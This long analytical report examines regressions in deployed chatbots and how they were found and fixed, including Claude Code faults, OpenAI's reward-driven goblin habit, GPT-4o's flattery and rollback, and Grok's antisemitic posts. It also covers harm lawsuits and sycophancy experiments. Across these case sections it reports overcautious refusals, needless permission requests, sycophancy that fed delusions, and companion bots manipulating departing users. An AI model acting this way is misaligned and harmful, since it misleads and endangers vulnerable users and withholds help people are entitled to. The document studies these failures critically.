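Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, the complaints again resembled normal variation.

Anthropic told users in a message inside the product that it had lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It then added reminders that users could change the setting, but most kept the new default. Others missed the message. One user wrote on Hacker News that they learned of the change only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work as a result. Although Anthropic knew what it had changed, it took a month to accept that its customers disliked the result.

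The reasoning bug was much harder to find. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and staff use all missed it. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning. The display change happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

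Anthropic called these idle sessions a corner case. Willison had 11 of them open when he read this, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A developer can avoid this mistake by checking how often a situation occurs in real use before leaving it out of the tests.

The most useful complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, who analysed the logs of 6,852 of her team's Claude Code sessions. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports her finding that the number of times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day. According to InfoQ, she also found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing it straight away.

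Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News in early April that the lower effort was deliberate, and that Laurenzo's logs might be misleading because the program had stopped showing users the model's reasoning. Both points were fair. Laurenzo dated the decline to around February, before any of the three changes, so those changes can't explain everything she saw. But Cherny did not mention the reasoning bug in his reply, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. A developer who already has one good explanation for complaints can easily overlook another.

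According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic admitted three missteps on 23 April. It had earlier pointed to deliberate changes listed in its public changelog, a response that left some users feeling "gaslit".

Finding a small decline can take a lot of testing. A system prompt instruction to keep answers short caused a 3% drop in performance in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic found only when it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each.

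An outside tracker would have needed much longer. The company Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to exceed about 13.8 percentage points to stand out in a day's results, 4.8 points in 350 tasks and 2.3 points in 1,400. A drop of 3 points would therefore take about 850 tasks, or 17 days, to stand out, and the instruction was in the product for four days. Such a tracker is better at finding lasting declines. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, the user qwesr123 pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month.

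Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests for every change to its system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. The gradual rollouts could help most, because the developer can compare complaints from users who have a change with complaints from everyone else in the same week. That comparison would have made it much easier to separate three overlapping faults.

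### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, a nearly harmless habit whose cause took the company months to find. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

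With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, staff and users noticed many more creatures. This time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per reply were therefore

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

times as common in the Nerdy style as elsewhere.

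The system prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit kept growing. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. Even so, as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Reinforcement learning had made a habit more likely in one setting, and the habit carried over to others. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's own answers as examples in later training, which probably reinforced it. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further checks turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

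OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the goblin references reappeared, even though that model never had a Nerdy setting. Staff noticed them as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. A fault can carry over when a developer starts training the next model before it understands what went wrong in the current one.

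A developer could catch this sort of habit earlier by comparing how often each word appears under the old and new versions in an A/B test, then reading examples of the words that have increased most. The developer wouldn't need to know in advance to look for goblins. The method would work less well for flattery, because a model can flatter someone by leaving out a criticism.

### How outsiders detect an unannounced change

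Outsiders can't read a company's traffic, but they can send a model the same prompt every hour and check whether the answers change. The difficulty is that answers vary anyway. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, get around this with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Some APIs return these numbers. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and average the numbers over many requests. They then compare two periods:

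$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens that the API returned, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. If $S$ is much larger than its usual fluctuations, something has probably changed. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

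The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models, for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, including one at xAI and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were to models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, two companies declined to give details and two did not reply. Without confirmation, it is hard to know how many of the 37 were real. The method also works only where an API returns log probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

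*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these prompts sometimes produce one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

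*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends a model 800 short requests, typically every few hours, and builds a statistical picture of its answers. In the paper's tests, the method detected a new model, a new version and a compressed version at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in randomness. The method also detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

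Model compression can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), researchers could recognise a completely different model, but none of the methods they tried reliably detected moderately compressed versions of the models Gemma and Mistral.

All these methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. Parasail's customers may not have noticed any difference. The methods would also have missed most of the regressions described here. The Claude Code faults didn't affect the API, and the goblins came with models that OpenAI had announced. Outsiders interested in sycophancy could best use these methods as a cheap alarm. They could save a model's answers to a few hundred test prompts, then rerun the prompts whenever the alarm goes off.

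### What makes detection fast or slow

The table gives dates for nine regressions. Where a company has published only a range or a deadline, the table does the same.

| Regression | Reached users | First signal | Cause found | Fixed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Complaints within days | Early assessment by 2 May | 28–29 April | Users, after testers' doubts |
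| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | Complaints in early August | By 4 September | 4–18 September | Users |
| Stray characters from Claude | 25 August 2025 | Complaints in late August | By 2 September | By 2 September | Users |
| Likely words dropped by Claude | 25–26 August 2025 | Complaints in late August | By 12 September | 4–12 September | Users and staff |
| Codex start-up fault | 1 October 2025 | Detailed report on 8 January 2026 | 8 January | 9 January | An outside developer |
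| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | Complaints about tone in November | March or April 2026 | Partly, from March | Users and staff |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Complaints in March | Known from the start | 7 April | Users |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | Complaints, date unpublished | By 10 April | 10 April | Users |
| Short answers in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | Broader test | By 20 April | 20 April | Staff investigating complaints |

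OpenAI recognised the flattery in GPT-4o within about three days, although many users liked it. The change was sudden and extreme, it reached everyone at about the same time, and anyone could post a screenshot of the chatbot praising an absurd business idea. OpenAI went back to the previous version, whose flattery was less conspicuous.

The slow cases lacked at least one of these features. Mentions of goblins became more common over several models, and a single mention could be charming. The misrouting affected few requests at first. Only people who returned to old sessions could notice that reasoning had been deleted, and they couldn't easily tell that others had the same problem. Precise reports sped up repairs, as the one-day fix for the Codex fault shows, so a feedback button that records the software version and settings is more useful than a thumbs-down alone.

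If a chatbot slowly became more agreeable about people's marriages or medical fears, complaints would probably come late, if at all. Each user sees only their own conversations and may welcome the change. A developer would have a better chance of noticing by grading a sample of responses against a fixed standard, but no regression in the table was first discovered that way.

Published cases are a biased selection, so this doesn't show that graded samples are useless. Companies rarely report publicly on a fault that their monitoring caught within an hour, and they can't report one that nobody has noticed, so the table probably leaves out the fastest and slowest detections. All nine cases also come from two companies, and four concern programming tools, whose users often find out quickly when something doesn't work.

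A developer could get better evidence by testing its own monitoring. It could use a deliberately flattering model to write replies to past conversations, without showing them to users. It could then mix these replies into the sample that graders check and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice.

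## Rolling back and patching

A developer has four main ways to repair an update that has gone wrong. The quickest ones change the least, so developers often use one to limit the damage while they prepare a more thorough fix.

| Repair | Time | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Hours | Tone, verbal habits, a bad instruction | The tendency in the weights |
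| Limiting or withdrawing a feature | Hours to days | Faults that appear only in certain conditions | The same behaviour everywhere else |
| Returning to an earlier version | About a day | Anything the update introduced | Faults that the earlier version shares |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | The tendency itself | The harm done while users wait |

### What each repair changes

In April 2025 OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began rolling the model back. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new prompts, based on copies a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one included the line "you adapt to the user's tone and preference". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. In its longer account, OpenAI attributed the problem to training and didn't mention the system message.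 Both may have contributed, in which case the edit removed part of the cause and suppressed some of the effect of training.

Editing a model's prompt can only partly override what the model learned in training. In July 2025 xAI tried to make its chatbot Grok less like the "legacy media" that Elon Musk disliked, mostly by changing its prompt. The Decoder reports that in tests by The New York Times, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half the questions but still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. xAI wanted those answers to change and could try as many wordings as it liked, so the result is a fair indication of how uneven a prompt's effect can be.

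Restricting a product works best when a fault appears only in some conditions. Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, in early 2023. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount, it made threats in long conversations and told a Times columnist that it loved him. That February, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Its engineers could do this without knowing why long conversations went wrong, but the limit also ended those that were going well. At the extreme, a developer can switch the whole product off, as Microsoft did in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that users had baited Tay into praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release.

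A developer can restrict a model more narrowly by sending some conversations to a different one. In 2025, as an interim protection, OpenAI redirected the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, and said the model now handled such conversations just as well as the reasoning models.

A company can also roll back a model without knowing what caused the fault. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The new version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. This is a rare published case in which a company says it caught a fault through monitoring rather than complaints. Moving hundreds of millions of people between versions takes time, though. OpenAI spread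 the GPT-4o rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Only retraining changes what the model has learned. It fails if the developer has misunderstood the cause of the problem, or finds the cause after the next model has begun training, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

Developers can't impose any of these repairs on a model whose weights they have published. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A downloaded copy keeps working on its owner's machine without any connection to OpenAI, and the owner writes the system prompt. OpenAI can publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to adopt it, but it can't delete the old copies or the modified models people have built from them. Developers who release weights therefore have a much stronger reason to test for longer before release.

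### A rollback to another flattering model

How well a rollback works depends on the version it restores. After withdrawing HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI returned to GG, which it had released in late March. OpenAI described GG as "more balanced", which it was compared with HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

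GG remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. OpenAI had said after the rollback that it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Its release notes for those months list an edit to GPT-4o's instructions about generating images, but no further change to its personality. OpenAI may have made small changes without listing them.

A mild fault that lasts for months can add up to more than a severe one that lasts for days. Let $m$ be the number of replies a day in which flattery is a real possibility, $q$ the share that are flattering, $q_0$ the share that would be acceptable, and $T$ the number of days. The number of excess flattering replies is

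$$E = m(q - q_0)T$$

Suppose, using invented rates, that $q_0$ is 5%, HH flattered people in 30% of these replies, and GG did so in 10%. HH was in general use for about four days, so $E = m$. GG was the default for about 100 days after its return, so $E = 5m$. HH's flattery was more extreme, so a single reply from it may have done more harm. Still, the rollback probably left most of the flattery in place, even though it ended the news story.

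OpenAI could have rolled back further and accepted worse coding for a few months. It could also have kept GG for technical questions and sent personal ones to an older version, much as it later redirected conversations about distress. Both options would have been easier if it had released personality changes separately from ability changes. The two can't be separated completely, because training for one can affect the other, but a developer that bundles them on purpose has to keep or give up both when something goes wrong.

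### Grok's sixteen hours

System prompts are so easy to change that an edit can cause a fault as quickly as it can fix one. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget, xAI said that a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok received. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

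xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. By its own timeline, the instructions stayed live until about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours while the company investigated. It could have switched the chatbot off first and looked for the cause afterwards.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect a post's tone in its answer, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, these instructions led Grok to join in. The tone instruction resembles the line in GPT-4o's prompt, although the results were very different. Developers should probably test any such instruction with users whose tone a chatbot should not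 match.

The account is plausible but may be incomplete. xAI had deliberately told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers by 6 July, the day before the accident. The Decoder reports that after the antisemitic posts, xAI removed this permission from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. That may have been a precaution, or xAI may have suspected the permission had contributed to the posts. But a similar permission appeared in the prompt for Grok 4.

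An earlier change to Grok's instructions had also gone wrong. In May 2025 the chatbot repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI attributed to "an unauthorized modification" of its system prompt. If a single prompt edit can change how a chatbot talks to millions of people, it needs the same review and testing as new weights, or at least a quick version of them.

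The July fault also caused a problem after xAI fixed it. A week later, xAI had to edit Grok 4's prompt because the model was answering "MechaHitler" when asked for its surname. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison, Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral jokes about the earlier episode. xAI added a line telling the model not to rely on what past versions of Grok had said. Even if a developer withdraws a bad version within a day, its answers stay on the web, where later models may find them.

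### From flattering to condescending

A repair can also overcorrect. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users called it "sterile" and complained that it answered "briefly and dryly", according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. OpenAI promised to make GPT-5 warmer. These complaints don't prove that OpenAI had overcorrected, because people who enjoyed being flattered would find an honest model cold.

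The evidence is better for GPT-5.2 Instant, since OpenAI came to agree with its critics. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026) reports that users felt "infantilized" when the chatbot told them to take a breath and they only wanted information, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the older model could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. The older model was also too cautious. When asked to help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, it began with a long explanation of what it would not do, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the weight of the arrow.

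The wording suggests that this tone came from efforts to make ChatGPT safer for people in distress, though that isn't certain. Phrases that might comfort someone who is panicking are irritating to someone who isn't.

OpenAI seems to have had trouble settling on a tone. In January it edited GPT-5.2 Instant to be more conversational, and 19 days later it made the model more "measured and grounded". GPT-5.3 Instant followed on 3 March, and 13 days later OpenAI had to correct the new model's teasing phrases. TechRadar's *These 5 prompts* compared GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant on the same prompts and found that some of the awkward caveats remained.

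One of OpenAI's own examples shows that the repair was only partial. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opens by assuring them that they are "not broken", and OpenAI praises GPT-5.3 Instant for leaving this out. But the new answer still contains a good deal of flattery. It says that finding love there is "harder for high-quality people" and credits the user with wanting authenticity and depth, although the user had written only one short question. The model may have had a stored profile, because it also mentions that the user is about to move to New York.

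Developers are more likely to overcorrect if they measure only the fault they are trying to remove. In an invented example, testers submit both bad and good job applications and count how often the model praises each kind.

| Version | Praises bad letters | Praises good letters |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 30% | 95% |
| Patch A | 5% | 55% |
| Patch B | 10% | 92% |

Patch A would score higher on a test made up only of bad letters, because it has mostly learned to withhold praise. Patch B is better for nearly everyone because it can still distinguish good letters from bad ones. Similarly, a developer who tests whether a model comforts people in a crisis should also check that it doesn't comfort people who are only asking about archery.

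### When users grieve for the old model

Some users don't want the repair. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and people who considered the old model a friend or confidant said they were grieving. Within days, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could have it back, and admitted that the company had underestimated how much they valued it. Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back just preferred its writing, but the group probably also included many of the people most at risk from its flattery.

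In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how people react to such changes, using the launch of GPT-5 and a February 2023 change to Replika, an AI companion app. Replika's maker removed erotic role play for everyone after Italy's data protection authority objected to the risks for minors. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators began posting links to suicide prevention hotlines.

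The 2026 study covers 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), a language model classified the emotions in each post and looked for mentions of loss or mental health, and two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
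|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts afterwards | 38% | 33% |
| Main emotions | Lasting sadness | Anger and surprise |
| Posts about the loss of an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main one, active Replika users imagined losing their companion and expected to grieve more than they would for a car, a favourite app or a video game character, but less than for a pet.

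In Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), De Freitas acknowledges two limits of the research. The researchers counted words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", and did not assess anyone clinically. People who post on Reddit may also be unusually heavy users. A further problem is that contented users have little reason to post after an update, so the share of negative posts can rise much more than the share of unhappy people.

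Negative posts fell faster in the ChatGPT forum than in Replika's, possibly for several reasons. Infobae links the difference to OpenAI's advance announcement of GPT-5, whereas Replika's users discovered the change for themselves. GPT-4o was also back within days for paying users, while Replika didn't restore the old behaviour for people who had joined before February until 24 March, after the study's 30 days had ended. GPT-4o's quick return could explain part of the difference, and so could the fact that many more people use Replika for romance.

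Researchers also disagree about whether to call this attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct addiction. Another review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, also says the evidence doesn't establish dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder. The Decoder reports on a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, about 27% of which showed emotional attachment. The study concluded that attachment alone did not drive the protest and that the main cause was OpenAI forcing people to switch.

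De Freitas told Infobae that the harm comes from companies breaking the bond abruptly, not from the bond itself. His data can't show that the bond itself does no harm, because the study looked at what happened when it broke and not at how people fared while it lasted. The claim about abrupt breaks is better supported. He recommends that companies make changes gradually and let people use earlier versions, which seems sensible even if the protesters were mostly annoyed at having no choice.

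OpenAI handled the final withdrawal somewhat better. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because free users could not. With 800 million weekly users, 0.1% could also mean several hundred thousand people. They got 15 days' notice, although they had known since August that OpenAI might not keep the model. In May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire o3, a reasoning model, it gave users 90 days' notice.

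### Choosing the first repair

If a model has begun to flatter people, the developer should edit the prompt first and prepare a rollback at the same time. Suppose that the update adds 10 million flattering replies a day, that an edit takes two hours and removes half of them, and that a rollback takes a full day. With the rollback alone, users get all 10 million before the old version returns. With the edit as well, they get

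$$10 \times \frac{2}{24} + 5 \times \frac{22}{24} \approx 5.4 \text{ million}$$

The developer can spend that day testing several earlier versions against a fixed standard, then restore one that passes instead of defaulting to the most recent. If none passes, the developer should restore the best one with an edited prompt and set a date for a retrained model.

Forgetfulness needs a different first step, because the cause may well lie outside the model. The developer should send the same long conversation through the product and directly to the model. If the problem appears only in the product, as when Claude Code was deleting the model's earlier reasoning, the developer should undo recent changes to the software, starting with anything that handles history or memory. Editing the prompt won't help, since a model can't follow an instruction to remember text it never receives, and neither will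 returning to older weights. If the problem also appears when the model is called directly, the cause is more likely to be its weights or the servers, and a rollback makes sense.

A model that encourages dependence is the hardest of the three to repair, because the people most affected by it may also suffer most from a sudden change. The developer can start by removing behaviour that nobody is likely to miss, such as manipulative replies when users say goodbye. In separate research that Infobae describes, De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to companion apps 1,200 times, and 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. In some, the chatbot said that the user was leaving too soon, and in others that it existed only for them. In experiments with about 3,300 adults, such replies kept people talking up to 14 times longer after they had tried to leave. A developer can forbid these replies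 in the system prompt within hours, and can send conversations about self-harm to a safer model straight away.

The developer should change general warmth more slowly. It could give new users the corrected model at once, so nobody else becomes dependent on the old one, and let existing users keep the old version until an announced date. Two or three months might be reasonable, though nobody has tested how long people need. The drawback is that some will become more dependent in that time. If reviewers find that the old version is encouraging delusions or suicide, the developer should withdraw it immediately, tell people why, and have human support ready for those who are distressed by the change.

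## Harm done before the fix, and who answers for it

Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o had talked to it for months before OpenAI replaced it. A few of them, or their surviving relatives, say it did terrible harm. If they are right, the fixes came too late to prevent it. The evidence ranges from newspaper interviews to randomised experiments, and the most alarming evidence is the weakest at showing that the model caused the harm.

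### The case reports

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

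Such reports show that a chatbot can join in a delusion and add to it, but not how often this happens or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 died by suicide at roughly the world average of 9 per 100,000 a year, that would be about 45,000 deaths a year, or more than 800 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. A list of users who died is therefore weak evidence on its own, and what the chatbot said to them is much stronger. The list is also certain to be incomplete, since reporters can find only cases that somebody recognised and was willing to talk about.

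The best-known case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended and gave him practical information about a method. The public defender Eliza Orlins, who is openly hostile to OpenAI, summarises his parents' complaint in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. They allege that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and that the share about self-harm rose tenfold. The chatbot may have drawn him in, or he may have turned to it more as he got worse. Both could easily be true, and nobody can test this by repeating those months with a different model.

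Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it withdrew for flattery, so HH can't have contributed to his death. The other lawsuits also mostly blame something longer-lasting than HH. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege in their suit that the harm followed ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). That upgrade came almost a year before HH.

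A 2026 case suggests that the problem may have outlived GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that over three months ChatGPT led their son from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. He died on 22 April 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so at least the last two months of those conversations were with newer models. The family says he had no history of mental illness. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, part of what the families describe would not count as a regression, because each version could have behaved much like the one before and passed any comparison with it.

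### OpenAI's reply to the Raine family

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues he broke its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. The company also says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse. It accuses the family of quoting selectively from the logs. According to Orlins, it also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

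His history makes it harder to treat the chatbot as the only cause, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made no difference. Its answers matter most to a teenager who is already suicidal. The argument from the terms of service is much weaker. A developer that releases a product to hundreds of millions of people can be sure that some of them will bring it thoughts of suicide, whatever the terms say. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The court has sealed the logs, so outsiders can't check which side's selection from them is more misleading.

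### How many people are affected

OpenAI has published one estimate of how many users may be affected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its safety team analysed a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

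The figures show that a great many people in a fragile state talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT put them in that state, since people who already have psychosis use chatbots too. Small classification errors could also badly distort such low rates. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The method could also miss people, because someone with a delusion may never mention it in a way that a classifier would detect.

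Some mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range is for people who might be susceptible, whereas OpenAI's figure is for people who showed signs.

The timing is a more serious limitation. OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced the more flattering GPT-4o as the default, so the estimate doesn't cover the months that most of the early lawsuits are about. To learn whether GPT-4o made people worse, OpenAI would need the same measurement for both models, ideally from users randomly assigned to one or the other during the same weeks.

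### What experiments show

Researchers can establish cause by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, but so far they have done so only for milder effects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues, reports two such experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic or a more critical answer about it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

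| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The smaller effects are probably the better guide, because people know much more about their own quarrels than about invented ones and are harder to sway. Even so, a 10% drop in willingness to make amends after one conversation is large for a product people consult every day. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers higher and said they were more likely to use the chatbot that gave them again.

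Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect with politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, also from 2025. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and participants more certain of them, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and tended to see it as unbiased.

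*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, tested 557 people in 2026 on working out a hidden rule behind sets of numbers while a chatbot supplied examples. When the examples fitted their current guess, people rarely found the rule but grew more confident. They found it about five times as often when the examples came at random from everything the rule allowed. An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions did about as much harm as one told to be sycophantic. A chatbot can therefore mislead people by choosing evidence that fits what they already believe, even if it never praises them or says anything false.

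These experiments measured effects on judgement over minutes, in mostly healthy adults. None of them shows that sycophancy can produce psychosis, and it would be wrong to try to show this by experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the nearest thing to a long study, which OpenAI did with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In autumn 2024 the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study in which 981 people used the chatbot daily. Using the voice mode made no difference to how people fared. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to one more. The study also compared kinds of use rather than degrees of sycophancy.

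A developer could run the missing experiment ethically by testing the fix rather than the flawed model. Developers usually spread the release of a less sycophantic model over days or weeks anyway, so the developer could choose at random who gets it first. It could then follow both groups for three months to see whether fewer people in the first group showed signs of delusion or dependence. Because the later group would wait longer for a safer model, the developer should exclude anyone already in visible distress from the experiment and give them the new model at once.

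### A fault that brings fan mail

OpenAI's first warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The emails did not look like complaints, because the writers felt that the chatbot knew them better than anyone else did and was explaining the secrets of existence to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the behaviour "on our radar".

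OpenAI withdrew HH within days of releasing it. After the March emails, it took about five months to replace the default model with one that pushed back against delusions, and about seven to release an update specifically for users in distress. The company and product were the same over those months, but HH annoyed people who were well and readily posted screenshots, while the other fault pleased the people it was harming.

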